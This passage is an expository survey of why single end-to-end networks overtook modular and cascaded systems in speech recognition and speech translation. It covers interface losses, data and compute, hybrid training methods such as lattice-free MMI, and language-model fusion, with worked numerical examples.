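| Server system, 2020 test | 6.6% | 460 ms | 870 ms | 87 GB |
| Phone model, 2020 | 6.1% | 430 ms | 780 ms | 0.18 GB |
| Server system, 2021 test | 6.7% | 460 ms | 870 ms | 89 GB |
| Phone model, 2021 | 5.5% | 350 ms | 700 ms | 0.28 GB |

The waits leave out the time to send audio over a network, which would make the server system's wait longer. In the 2021 tests, human transcribers also judged 500 utterances on which the two systems disagreed. The phone model alone was right on 130 of them, and the server system alone on 36. On the rest, both were right or both were wrong. Most of the phone model's losses came from closing the microphone too soon, which cut "cookies from brownie mix" to "cookies from", for example.

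These figures are enough for a company to choose the new system, which was smaller, faster and more accurate. They are weaker evidence about why it did better, because the 2021 phone model was trained on 400,000 hours of speech and the server system's acoustic model on only 20,000.

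## The view that removing the interfaces made the difference

Google's phone recogniser had far more training data than the server system it beat, so its success doesn't settle why single networks won. One explanation is that a system built from parts loses something wherever one part passes its result to the next, and that a single network does better because it has no such interfaces.

The first advantage Li gives for single networks is that they "use a single objective function which is consistent with the ASR objective" (ASR is automatic speech recognition), while hybrid systems optimise their components separately, which "cannot guarantee the global optimum". Li presents the higher accuracy of single networks as a result of this difference. Prabhavalkar and colleagues are more cautious, writing that joint training "may help to avoid spurious optima from intermediate training stages".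 They add that a network learning directly from enough data avoids the errors in hand-made resources such as lexicons.

The best-known statement of the view is OpenAI's product announcement *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), which explains why the company replaced ChatGPT's voice mode. In the old version, one model transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third model read the reply aloud. As a result GPT-4, "the main source of intelligence, [...] loses a lot of information". It could not detect tone, background noise or the presence of several speakers, and it could not laugh, sing or express emotion. GPT-4o was a single network trained end-to-end on text, images and sound. The average delay before a reply fell from 5.4 seconds with GPT-4 to 0.32 seconds, though some of that may be because GPT-4o was also a faster model.

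The old voice mode was a *cascade*, a chain in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a second model translates or answers it. Speech translation, which turns speech in one language into text in another, long relied on the same design. Sperber and Paulik (2020), in *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise*, trace its faults to the approximations it makes. If X is the recording, W a possible transcript and E a translation, then

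P(E | X) = Σ over W of P(E | W, X) · P(W | X)

This factorization is exact. A cascade drops X from the first factor because its translator receives only the transcript, and so it discards information. It also replaces the sum with the single most probable transcript, which commits it to that transcript before translation begins. Finally, engineers trained the models for the two factors separately, on different data and for different goals. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

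### Deciding too early

Suppose a recogniser gives transcript A a probability of 0.55 and transcript B a probability of 0.45, and there are two possible translations.

| | Probability given A | Probability given B | Sum over both transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.375 |
| Translation 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.55 × 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.9 = **0.625** |

The cascade picks A and then translation 1, but summing over the transcripts puts translation 2 well ahead. Both parts worked correctly, since A is the likelier transcript and translation 1 is the likelier translation of A. The cascade still went wrong because the recogniser passed on only A, with no indication that B was almost as likely.

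This happens only if the recogniser is unsure and the rival transcripts lead to different translations. If A had a probability of 0.95, translation 1 would also have the higher total, 0.575 to 0.425, so committing to A would not change the result. Sperber and Paulik therefore predict that systems that avoid early decisions will gain most on recordings that are hard to hear, and little on clean ones.

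Voice assistants also had to decide early when the user had finished talking. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, Uberti and Malkani (2026) write that OpenAI's earlier voice systems left this to a tiny separate model, the turn detector. It had the same trouble with timing as the separate detector in Google's tests, and the large model could not start until the detector signaled that the user had finished. The single-network voice models that replaced the cascade still depended on a turn detector. OpenAI removed it from the audio path only in 2026, with GPT-Live, a model that listens and speaks at the same time.

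### Discarding information

If half the customers who answer "fine" are content and half are annoyed, and their tone of voice shows which, then the recording is enough to tell them apart. The transcript is the same for both groups, so a model that reads only this transcript can be right no more than half the time on average, however intelligent it is.

This is a case of the *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory. Processing a signal cannot add information about anything beyond what the signal already carried. If a recogniser produces the transcript W from the recording X alone, then for any quantity Y that someone wants to know,

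I(W; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the example, the recording carries one bit about the customer's mood and the transcript carries none. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) calls the difference between the two sides the "acoustic surplus" of a task. This surplus should be close to zero for answering factual questions and larger for recognising emotion or sarcasm.

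Tone can matter for translation too. Sperber and Paulik give the sentence "this is my niece, Lucy", which may introduce Lucy to someone or tell Lucy who the niece is. A Japanese translation puts the name in a different place in each case. In "Will you have cheese or jam", the melody of the sentence determines whether cheese and jam are the only choices or just two suggestions, and Japanese uses different words for "or" and "which" in the two cases.

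The inequality also applies inside a single network. Each layer works only from the output of the layer before it, so information about the recording can be lost between layers but never gained. A cascade loses tone because people chose the transcript as the interface. Joint training adjusts the layers that discard useful information, provided that losing it causes errors on the training examples, which it often doesn't. Translated speech is scarce, so most direct speech translators also learn from written translations, and Sperber and Paulik warn that this may make them less sensitive to tone. Having access to the audio also doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Billa tested openly available *speech LLMs*, large language models that take encoded audio directly as input, and found that they mostly did no better than cascades at recognising emotion and sarcasm.

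### Training parts for different goals

Engineers usually tune a recogniser to minimise word errors. In *Why Word Error Rate Is Not a Good Metric*, He, Deng and Acero (2011) tested whether this is the right goal when the output will be machine-translated. They translated half an hour of a recorded English lecture into Chinese, using a classical recogniser and a system related to the phrase-based translator.

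They varied α, the weight of the language model in the recogniser's score. The word error rate (WER) was lowest at α = 12, where it was 19.6% and the translation scored 33.8 BLEU. Raising α to 18 worsened recognition, increasing the WER to 24.5%, but improved the translation by 1.2 BLEU points.

In one of their examples, the speaker said "i didn't ever really wanna do this". One version of the recogniser wrote "i can never really wanna do this", and another wrote "i ve never really want to do this". The second has two more word errors, because "wanna" was correct. But the translator had learned from formal text, where "want to" is common, and it translated the second version properly. Giving the language model more weight produces more grammatical English, which suits a translator trained on written text. In *Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy*,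 Wang, Acero and Chelba similarly concluded that more accurate recognition did not always mean better understanding in systems that interpret spoken requests.

The interface did harm translation, but Xiaodong He and colleagues reduced that harm while keeping the transcript. They tuned just three weights in the recogniser for BLEU, without changing the translator, and the score rose from 33.8 to 34.8. Tuning all the weights in both parts, with 20 candidate transcripts passed between them, raised it to 35.2. So about two-thirds of the gain came from giving the recogniser a better target. Both gains were statistically significant, but the lecture had only 313 sentences, so the exact figures may not carry over to other speech.

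### How much the old recognisers suffered

A speech translation cascade chooses a transcript before it starts translating. The classical speech recogniser didn't choose its phonemes before its words in this way, because its search combined the scores of all the parts before settling on any words. Prabhavalkar and colleagues call this the most prominent property that classical recognisers and single networks share. The classical search did discard weak candidates along the way, but the search through a single network's outputs does too, and it usually keeps far fewer. Early decisions therefore can't explain much of the change in speech recognition.

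Phrase-based translation systems also combined all their scores before choosing a translation. They made their harmful early decision during training, when the word alignment step passed on yes-or-no links between words without the probabilities of those links.

Li's argument rests on the remaining complaint, that the components were trained separately. Prabhavalkar and colleagues doubt that this hurt accuracy. A separate language model has its own objective, but it may gain more from training on text without recordings than it loses from that objective. Its objective is also close to the goal of accurate recognition, since language models that predict text better tend to give lower word error rates. Discriminative training brought the acoustic model closer to that goal too, and it can take the language model into account.

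Li's phrase about the global optimum also overstates what joint training achieves. A jointly trained network differs from a well-trained hybrid only in degree. Gradient descent on a deep network is not guaranteed to find the best parameters, and the usual objective for a single network is the probability of the correct transcript, which is related to the number of word errors but not identical to it.

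### Softer interfaces

Early decisions matter in cascades, but a cascade can pass on more than one transcript. The simplest way is to pass on an *n-best list*, the n most probable transcripts with their scores. Tran, Thulke and colleagues translated each transcript on the list, multiplied the transcript's probability by that of its translation, and chose the translation with the highest product. In the example above, transcript A with translation 1 scores 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33, and transcript B with translation 2 scores 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405, so this method chooses translation 2 without changing either model.

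Lists are wasteful because most of their transcripts differ in only a word or two. A lattice stores the shared words once and branches only where the transcripts differ. If ten places in a sentence each have two possible words, a list needs 1,024 transcripts to cover every combination, while a lattice needs 20 words at those places.

Ordinary neural translators read one word after another, so they can't take a lattice, which branches into alternative transcripts. Sperber, Neubig and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Lattice-to-Sequence Models for Uncertain Inputs*, built an encoder that can. Where several paths meet, it combines the states from all the preceding words, giving less weight to improbable ones, and the attention mechanism also favours probable words. On two collections of Spanish telephone calls translated into English, this scored 1.4 and 0.8 BLEU higher than a strong translator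 that read only the best transcript. Without the probabilities, the lattice helped very little, apparently because the translator had no information about how likely each alternative was.

Kumar, Post and colleagues (2014), in *Some Insights from Translating Conversational Telephone Speech*, measured how much of the damage such repairs could undo. They used the same kind of Spanish calls, an older phrase-based translator and three recognisers of increasing quality. They also retrained the translator on the recognisers' faulty transcripts, paired with correct English. For example, the recogniser often wrote "si" (if) for "sí" (yes), and a translator trained on many examples of this error can learn to account for it.

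| Input to the translator (BLEU) | Recogniser with 39.8% WER | 37.0% WER | 34.5% WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best transcript | 30.7 | 33.5 | 33.7 |
| Lattice | 30.9 | 33.2 | 35.3 |
| Best transcript, retrained translator | 32.6 | 34.9 | 36.0 |
| Lattice, retrained translator | 32.9 | 35.2 | 36.6 |
| Most accurate path in the lattice | 39.3 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| Correct human transcript | 62.7 | 62.7 | 62.7 |

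The lattice alone changed BLEU by between −0.3 and +1.6 points, and retraining alone added 1.4 to 2.3. With both remedies, the two parts are still trained separately. Finding the most accurate path requires the correct transcript, so that row shows roughly how much a perfect choice within the lattice would add. With the best recogniser, that choice would have added 8.8 points, of which the two remedies together gained 2.9. A further 20 points separate the most accurate path from the human transcript, because the lattice doesn't contain all the correct words. With a recogniser this weak, the interface accounts for less than a third of the total loss, and Kumar and colleagues conclude that recognition itself was the larger obstacle.

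*Tight Integrated End-to-End Training for Cascaded Speech Translation* (Bahar, Bieschke and colleagues, 2020) directly compared softer interfaces with joint training. It kept both parts of a cascade but had the recogniser pass on a probability for every word in its vocabulary at each position, instead of one chosen word. Because probabilities change smoothly, training can use translation errors to adjust the recogniser. On four tasks, the resulting system beat ordinary cascades by up to 1.8 BLEU.

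Tran, Thulke and colleagues (2022), in *Does Joint Training Really Help Cascaded Speech Translation?*, repeated this method on English TED talks translated into German. They also tested a second form of joint training, which sums over several transcripts as in the formula above, and the n-best search, which involves no joint training. They then ran all the experiments again after *fine-tuning* the recogniser and the translator separately, which means training each one further on talks alone.

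| System (BLEU on the larger gain's test set) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cascade | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| Word probabilities passed on, joint training | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Several transcripts, joint training | 30.0 | 30.5 |
| Several transcripts, no joint training | 29.4 | 30.8 |
| Translator given the correct transcript | 32.5 | 33.7 |

Joint training helped before fine-tuning, but its advantage disappeared afterwards. On a second test set, all three alternatives scored 29.4 and the ordinary cascade scored 29.1. Tran and colleagues attribute the earlier advantage to joint training exposing the models to more of the right kind of data, which an ordinary cascade can get by simpler means. They tested one language pair and one kind of speech, and every system they compared kept some form of transcript. The result is therefore evidence against joint training in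 particular, and does not show what happens when the transcript is removed entirely.

They also translated the recogniser's top four transcripts of each sentence and kept the translation that best matched the human one. This scored 34.2, higher than translating the correct transcript. They take this as a sign that better ranking of transcripts could prevent most error propagation. But the comparison is too generous, because picking the best of four translations by checking them against the human translation raises the score even if the transcripts are no better. The correct transcript had only one translation.

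In the bottom row of the table, a translator given the correct words without the audio still beat every system that started from the audio. On these talks, recognition errors therefore did more harm than the missing tone of voice. BLEU may understate the harm from missing tone, since it counts matching words and a misplaced emphasis may change few of them.

### Eight meanings of "end-to-end"

This view is hard to test partly because the term "end-to-end" combines several claims. Prabhavalkar and colleagues list eight things it can mean in speech recognition. Classical and hybrid systems already had some of these properties, and many systems called end-to-end lack others.

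| Meaning | Classical and hybrid recognisers | Single networks in practice |
|---|---|---|
| One model, with no separate acoustic and language models | No | Yes, but many add an outside language model |
| All evidence combined before the decision | Yes | Yes |
| All parameters trained together for the final goal | No, but discriminative training comes closer | Yes, usually with a stand-in for word errors |
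| One kind of training data | No, recordings and text | Often not, because text is easier to get |
| Training from scratch | Usually not, but possible | Not always |
| No lexicon, phoneme set or other outside knowledge | Usually not | Largely |
| Output spelled from letters, with no fixed word list | Possible | Mostly subwords, which a separate procedure chooses |
| A general design that learns the task's constraints from data | No, the hidden Markov model moves only forwards | True of attention, but CTC and the transducer also move only forwards |

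Researchers can change many of these one at a time. Bahar and colleagues trained a cascade jointly but kept the word-by-word interface. Sperber and Paulik describe a "triangle" design that keeps the interface but also gives the translator the audio, which contains information the transcript left out. A direct speech translator can work without a transcript when translating and still depend on transcripts in training. When an "end-to-end" system beats a modular one, the result is therefore weak evidence that any single item on the list made the difference, unless the other items stayed the same.

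OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) repeats the criticism that cascades lose information between models, but the system it describes also divides work between models. One network still handles both listening and speaking. When a question needs a web search or longer reasoning, that network passes the task to a separate model, at first GPT-5.5, and keeps the conversation going until the answer comes back. OpenAI says it separated the two so that it can swap in a better reasoning model whenever one is ready.

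## The view that better learning, data and computing power made the difference

Single networks arrived in the same decade as deep learning, graphics processors (GPUs) fast enough to train deep networks, and much larger collections of transcribed speech and translated text. A system that adopted all of these and also dropped the interfaces between modules could owe its success to any of these changes. Bell and colleagues open their survey by crediting the dramatic recent progress in speech recognition to larger training sets, neural models and the computing power to train them. They later describe the move to end-to-end models but don't list it among the causes.

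### What "The Bitter Lesson" claims

People often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019), in support of this view. Sutton argues that general methods that use computation beat all others in the long run, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He names two such methods, search and learning. In his account, building researchers' knowledge of a problem into a system helps at first, but then stops helping, and an approach that relies on more computation eventually overtakes it. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

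The speech example begins with a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which were more statistical and needed much more computation, and these won. Sutton calls deep learning "the most recent step in this consistent direction", since it relies even less on human knowledge and uses even more computation and data.

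So Sutton counts the hidden Markov model, the core of the modular recogniser, among the winners. He does not discuss interfaces, separately trained parts or joint training in his essay. He also does not distinguish a deep network inside a hybrid system from one that does the whole task, and both fit his description of deep learning in speech.

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is relevant to interfaces that consist of human knowledge, such as a phoneme inventory or a hand-made lexicon, because he expects that kind of knowledge to become a hindrance. But a cascade of two large networks, each trained on a great deal of data, is still modular and contains little such knowledge, so the essay gives no reason to expect it to lose to an end-to-end model. The essay also can't show how much methods, data and computers each contributed, because all three changed together in its historical examples.

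### Large gains with the interfaces in place

Hybrid systems come closer to a test of this view, because engineers changed only the acoustic model. Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2012), in *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, used 24 hours of spoken searches from Bing's mobile app. Their best system with a Gaussian acoustic model got 63.8% of test sentences entirely right. Replacing the Gaussian model with a network with five hidden layers raised this to 69.6%, which reduced the number of wrong sentences by 16%.

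The biggest single improvement in their experiments came from training the network to predict the tied triphone states already developed for Gaussian systems, instead of the states of plain phonemes. With one hidden layer, this change raised the share of development sentences the network got right from 59.3% to 68.1%, compared with 65.5% for the Gaussian system. Going from one hidden layer to five added only another 2.2 points.

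*Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) applied the method to Switchboard, a standard collection of telephone conversations, and cut the WER from 27.4% to 18.5%, a relative reduction of 33%. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a review by four research groups, gives the intermediate steps. All the systems below learned from 309 hours of speech except the last, which learned from 2,000.

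| Acoustic model | Parameters | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 29.4 million | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 43.6 million | 29.4% |
| The same, with five neighbouring frames on each side | 45.1 million | 25.7% |
| Network with seven hidden layers | 45.1 million | 19.6% |
| The same, with better-aligned training labels | 45.1 million | 18.6% |
| The same, with most of the weights removed | 15.2 million | 18.5% |
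| Gaussian mixtures, 2,000 hours, adapted to each speaker | 102.4 million | 18.6% |

Depth made the largest difference, 6.1 points with no increase in parameters. The neighbouring frames contributed 3.7 points. A defender of the interface view could fairly point out that these frames widened an interface, since the acoustic model now received more of the sound at once. But it took a better learner to make the wider interface useful. Gaussian systems could not have made much use of the extra frames, because their usual form needs uncorrelated inputs and neighbouring frames are strongly correlated.

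Neural networks' relative reductions in WER ranged from 7% on broadcast news, where the Gaussian system already used elaborate speaker adaptation, to 33% on Switchboard. Hinton and colleagues report that, on broadcast news with 50 hours of training data, the neural network had a WER of 17.5%, against 18.8% for the Gaussian system. On YouTube videos with 1,400 hours, the rates were 47.6% and 52.3%. On Google's voice input, a network trained on 5,870 hours had a WER of 12.3%, against 16.0% for a Gaussian system trained on far more speech.

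By 2013 the WER reduction on Switchboard had passed 40%. Seide (2013), in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, called it "arguably the largest gain obtained through a single technology in ASR". Google later cut the WER on searches by 13% when it replaced a phone-sized modular recogniser with a plain transducer. The tasks and starting points differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the larger gain came before systems dropped the interfaces between modules.

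Computing power helps explain why this hadn't happened in the 1990s, when researchers already had hybrid systems. Dahl and colleagues trained their best system on only 24 hours of speech, which took about four days on one GPU. They estimated that an ordinary processor would have needed about three months. Gaussian systems had long had an advantage because they were much easier to train on many computers at once. Hinton and colleagues add that the learning algorithms of the 1990s were not good enough for networks with many layers.

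A deep network inside the old modular design also beats the Gaussian system by a wide margin, so comparing a single deep network with a Gaussian system reveals very little about the effect of the interfaces. Removing them could still bring a further gain.

### Training one part for the whole sentence

The networks in the early hybrids still mostly learned to identify the state at each frame rather than to get whole sentences right, a weakness emphasised in the interface view. *Sequence-discriminative training* reduces this mismatch without merging the parts.

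Its classic form is *maximum mutual information* (MMI), which researchers proposed for speech in the 1980s. Maximum likelihood, the basic recipe for Gaussian systems, is the best way to train a model if the model's assumptions are true. Bell (2019), in *Lattice-free MMI training*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, explains that the assumptions of hidden Markov models are plainly false for speech, and that it may therefore be better to train directly for telling the right sentence from the wrong ones. With a fixed language model, MMI maximises

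F = Σ over u of log [ p(Xᵤ | Wᵤ)^κ P(Wᵤ) / Σ over W of p(Xᵤ | W)^κ P(W) ]

Here Xᵤ is a training recording, Wᵤ is its correct transcript, and κ scales the acoustic score. The numerator is the recogniser's combined score for the correct transcript, and the denominator is the sum of the combined scores for all possible transcripts. The fraction is the probability that the recogniser as a whole gives to the correct transcript.

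Suppose the speaker said "stop that" and the only serious rival is "stop hat". The acoustic model slightly prefers the rival, by 3 to 2, and the language model prefers the correct version by 3 to 1. The combined scores are 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 1 = 3, so the correct transcript has a probability of 2/3. To improve on this, training compares two numbers for every state at every moment:

∂F / ∂ log p(xₜ | j) = γⁿᵘᵐ(j, t) − γᵈᵉⁿ(j, t)

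The first is the probability of being in state j at time t given the correct transcript, and the second is the same probability averaged over all transcripts. During "stop", both transcripts use the same states, so the two probabilities are equal and the scores don't change. At the next sound, the first probability is 1 for the "th" state and the second is 2/3, so training raises that state's score in proportion to the difference, 1/3. For the "h" state the probabilities are 0 and 1/3, so training lowers its score by the same amount.

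If the language model had assigned "stop that" 300 times the probability of the alternative, the correct transcript would already have had a probability of 600/603, and the force would have been only 0.005. Training would then barely adjust the acoustic model to make a distinction that the language model already makes. Training changes only the acoustic model's parameters, but those changes depend on what the other parts of the system do.

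The difficult part is the denominator, because there are far too many possible transcripts to score. The traditional solution is to run an existing recogniser over each training recording, save its plausible rivals in a lattice, and add up only those. Povey, Peddinti and colleagues (2016), in *Purely sequence-trained neural networks for ASR based on lattice-free MMI*, found a way to do without the lattices:

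1. They replaced the word-level language model in the denominator with a small model of phoneme sequences, which predicts each phoneme from up to three before it.
2. They compiled this model and the phonemes' hidden Markov models into a single graph of all the sequences it allows. For Switchboard the graph had about 24,000 states and 220,000 transitions.
3. They had the network produce outputs for only one frame in three, and cut the recordings into pieces of about 1.5 seconds.
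4. They computed the sum over the whole graph on a GPU, with the same kind of running total that CTC uses.

With 300 hours of Switchboard data, frame-by-frame training gave a WER of 18.2%. Adding a lattice-based stage lowered it to 16.9%, while lattice-free MMI gave 15.5%. The recogniser still used a lexicon and a separate language model, and an older Gaussian system supplied approximate phoneme times for training. In the same year, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, used lattice-free MMI in a modular recogniser that improved on the best published result on Switchboard.

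Lattice-free MMI also removed the need for κ, which does the same job as the language-model weight that engineers used to set by trial. Hidden Markov models treat neighbouring frames as independent, which greatly exaggerates the strength of the acoustic evidence, so κ is usually about 1/12. Bell points out that with lattice-free MMI, the acoustic model learns the right scale as part of a whole-sentence model.

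Povey and colleagues note that MMI and CTC both maximise the probability of the correct transcript, so a modular recogniser can also have one objective that matches the task, which is much of the case for single networks. In *End-to-end speech recognition using lattice-free MMI*, Hadian, Sameti and colleagues (2018) trained the acoustic network in one stage from random weights, with no Gaussian system, alignments or decision trees. On 300 hours of Switchboard, this was only 0.5 points worse than the regular method. They called it "end-to-end", although their best recogniser still had a pronunciation lexicon and an outside language model. A single network remains distinctive because training adjusts all of it, including whatever serves as the lexicon and the language model.

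The benefit of whole-sentence training also depends on the network. In Povey and colleagues' tests, it cut the WER by a relative 15% for a network that processed a limited stretch of sound, but by only 3% for a stronger one that processed the recording in both directions. A stronger network can apparently learn some of what whole-sentence training provides without being trained that way.

### Why the two causes may need each other

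An intermediate view is that joint training helps, but only once there is enough data. A single network has to learn pronunciations and word sequences from transcribed recordings alone, so with few recordings it has less information than a modular system. With many recordings, it can learn pronunciations and patterns that the lexicon's builders missed.

Researchers who worked on both kinds of system reported this pattern. Povey and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the only reported successes of CTC had come with huge amounts of data, and that they had failed to make it beat ordinary hybrids with hundreds of hours of speech. Hadian and colleagues wrote in 2018 that attention models had been less effective for speech unless the training data was very large. Raissi, Beck and colleagues mentioned in *Towards Consistent Hybrid HMM Acoustic Modeling* (2021) that speech researchers often stress the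 advantage of hybrids when data is scarce.

Hadian and colleagues' results allow a more direct check on one part of the argument. They trained the same type of network to recognise either phonemes, with a pronunciation lexicon, or letters, with words spelled out, and used a word-level language model in both cases.

| Training data | WER with phonemes | WER with letters | Relative advantage of phonemes |
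|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours, read newspaper text | 3.0% | 4.1% | 27% |
| 300 hours, telephone calls | 9.6% | 10.9% | 12% |
| 2,000 hours, telephone calls | 8.6% | 9.3% | 8% |

The first row involves an easier kind of speech, so the better comparison is between the last two. The hand-made pronunciations helped less as the amount of recorded speech grew, but they still helped at 2,000 hours.

Whole-sentence training on its own does not seem to need much data. In Povey and colleagues' experiments, lattice-free MMI cut the WER by 11% relative to frame-by-frame training on 80 hours of meetings, and by 14% on 2,100 hours of telephone calls. A system probably needs a lot of data when it has to learn from recordings what a lexicon and a text-trained language model would otherwise provide.

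If this position is right, the two causes are complements, meaning that each is worth more in the presence of the other, and the question of how much of the improvement each one produced has no single answer. These made-up error rates show why:

| | 300 hours | 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Modular system | 14% | 9% |
| Single network | 20% | 7% |

A field that moves from the top left to the bottom right gains 7 points. If it collects the data first, the data adds 5 points and the new design adds 2. If it changes the design first, the new design lowers the score by 6 points and the data then adds 13. Both accounts are correct, so whether the design's contribution is positive or negative depends on the order of the changes.

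### What each explanation predicts

The explanations imply different results when a single network and a modular system with similarly powerful networks learn from the same data.

| Explanation | With little transcribed data | With a great deal |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces cause the losses | Single network wins | Single network wins |
| Learning, data and computing power caused the gains | Roughly equal | Roughly equal |
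| Joint training and data are complements | Modular system wins | Single network wins |

The same predictions apply to translation, where the hybrids are phrase-based systems with neural components. If the second explanation is right, a modular system should also improve about as much as a single network when both get more data.

For speech, a fair test needs a hybrid with whole-sentence training. Otherwise, the single network's advantage may come from a better training objective that the hybrid could also have used. "The same data" is harder to define. If both systems get the same recordings, the modular one still has its lexicon and perhaps billions of words of text. Removing these makes the data equal but also removes the main practical reason for building a recogniser from parts.

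## The view that separate parts had advantages worth keeping

A classical recogniser had a separate language model that could learn from text alone, whereas a single network trained on transcribed recordings has no direct way to use such text. McDermott, Sak and Variani point out in *A Density Ratio Approach to Language Model Fusion* (2020) that there is typically orders of magnitude more text without audio than transcribed speech. On this view, single networks lost a useful ability to learn from that text, and researchers have since had to restore part of it.

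Separate parts were also easy to change. To move a recogniser from telephone calls to news, engineers could keep the acoustic model and replace the language model with one trained on news text. To add a name, they wrote its phonemes into the lexicon and gave it a probability in the language model, which took minutes and required no recordings. If the recogniser wrote "stop hat" for "stop that", they could compare the acoustic and language scores of the two transcripts to see which part caused the error. A single network gives each transcript only one score. Prabhavalkar and colleagues list this loss of modularity among the open problems, since modularity might make models easier to explain and reuse. That benefit is hard to measure, but the others can be measured by word error rate.

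On accuracy, Prabhavalkar and colleagues write that it "remains unclear" whether separating the acoustic and language models is a disadvantage "or rather an advantage".

A separate language model can also increase errors if it doesn't suit the speech being recognized. *Toward Cross-Domain Speech Recognition with End-to-End Models* (Nguyen, Stüker and Waibel, 2020) describes a hybrid system trained on 1,282 hours of telephone calls, lectures, audiobooks and news. With language models suited to each kind of speech, its WER was 5.8% on audiobooks and 18.3% on telephone calls. With the language model used for lectures and news, the rates rose to 8.6% and 22.5%. An attention network trained on the same recordings, with no outside language model, had rates of 7.6% and 18.2%. So the separate language model helped with audiobooks, but only if engineers knew in advance what kind of speech to expect.

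### Adding a language model during the search

The simplest way to give a single network the benefit of extra text is *shallow fusion*, which adds an outside language model's score during the search:

score(W) = log P(W | X) + λ log P(W) + β · (number of labels)

Each time the network adds a label to a partial transcript, the search multiplies the language model's log-probability for that label by λ and adds the result to the network's score. A transducer's blank adds no text, so only the network scores it. Engineers set λ and β by testing values on held-out recordings.

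Shallow fusion needs no retraining, and the language model can again be swapped for another. Researchers also tried *deep fusion*, in which a small learned gate controls how much the language model contributes at each step. *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025), a survey, describes the gains from deep fusion as modest and says few researchers have developed it further.

The formula for shallow fusion looks like the classical one, but it has a flaw that the classical one lacks. A classical recogniser multiplies p(X | W), which depends on the sound, by P(W), which depends on the words. A single network returns P(W | X), and by Bayes' rule this already contains a preference for some word sequences over others:

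P(W | X) · P_new(W)^λ ∝ p(X | W) · P_train(W) · P_new(W)^λ

P_train is the probability of the words in the network's training transcripts, and P_new comes from the outside language model. The total includes both, so word preferences count twice. If both models learned from the same kind of speech, the total is too high for common phrases. If the outside model is meant to adapt the network to a new subject, word preferences from the old subject still influence the result.

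### Subtracting the internal language model

The network's own learned word preferences are its *internal language model*. The remedy for double counting is to estimate this model and subtract its score:

score(W) = log P(W | X) + λ log P_new(W) − μ log P_train(W)

Suppose a network trained on lectures is given a recording of a phone command that could be "call an" or "call Ann". The sound fits "call an" twice as well as "call Ann", and "call an" is ten times as common in lectures, so the network gives it 20 times the probability. In phone commands, "call Ann" is eight times as likely as "call an". The numbers are made up, and both weights are 1, so adding logarithms means multiplying probabilities and subtracting logarithms means dividing probabilities.

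| | "call an" | "call Ann" |
|---|---|---|
| Network | **0.952** | 0.048 |
| Language model for phone commands | 0.111 | **0.889** |
| Shallow fusion: the two multiplied | **0.106** | 0.042 |
| Internal language model | **0.909** | 0.091 |
| Shallow fusion divided by the internal model | 0.116 | **0.466** |

Shallow fusion still chooses "call an", because lecturers' preference for that phrase outweighs phone users' preference for "call Ann". Dividing out the lecturers' preference leaves odds of 2 to 1 for "call an" from the sound and 8 to 1 for "call Ann" from the new language model, so "call Ann" wins by 4 to 1.

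McDermott and colleagues at Google estimated the internal model by training an ordinary language model on the network's training transcripts, a method they call the *density ratio*. Their transducer was trained on 190,000 hours of YouTube videos and tested on spoken searches. The method assumes that the same words sound roughly alike in both settings, and that each model captures its own setting reasonably well. Predicting the next piece of a search with the YouTube language model was as hard as choosing among 36 equally likely options, compared with 11 for a language model trained on searches.

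The transducer alone had a WER of 17.5% on searches. Shallow fusion with the search language model lowered it to 14.5%, and subtracting the YouTube model as well lowered it to 12.5%. Bayes' rule justifies this method with both weights set at 1, but in a test with equal weights, the WER was over 16% at 1 and about 13% at 0.5. The best weights therefore had to be found by experiment, as in the classical recogniser.

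The density ratio requires an extra language model. Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2020), in *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*, instead estimated the internal language model from the network itself. Calculating it exactly would require averaging over every possible recording, which is impossible, so they set the encoder's contribution to zero. The basic transducer formula adds a score fₜ(k) from the sound to a score gᵤ(k) from the text, so this leaves only gᵤ(k). They then removed the blank and rescaled the other labels' probabilities to sum to 1. Newer transducers pass the sum through further layers, which makes the estimate rougher.

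With networks trained on 30,000 hours of speech, the method cut the WER by up to 15.5% compared with shallow fusion on audiobooks, which were new to the networks, and by up to 6.8% on Microsoft's own product tests. Those product tests resembled the training data, so double counting increases errors even when the subject hasn't changed.

McDermott and colleagues present the density ratio as the hybrid system's division by state frequencies, applied to whole sequences. To combine a single network properly with a language model, researchers had to recover an approximate acoustic score from a network designed without one. In *Internal Language Model Training for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Meng, Kanda and colleagues (2021) trained the network's text-processing components to also work alone as a language model, which they said made the network "more modular". In *Residual Language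 Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition*, Tsunoo, Kashiwagi and colleagues (2022) object that subtracting the internal language model's estimated score complicates the search and that the estimate may be inaccurate. They instead trained one model to represent the difference between the external and internal language models.

### Names and contacts

*Contextual biasing* raises the scores of a short list of phrases supplied for the occasion, as Google's phone recogniser did for contacts and songs.

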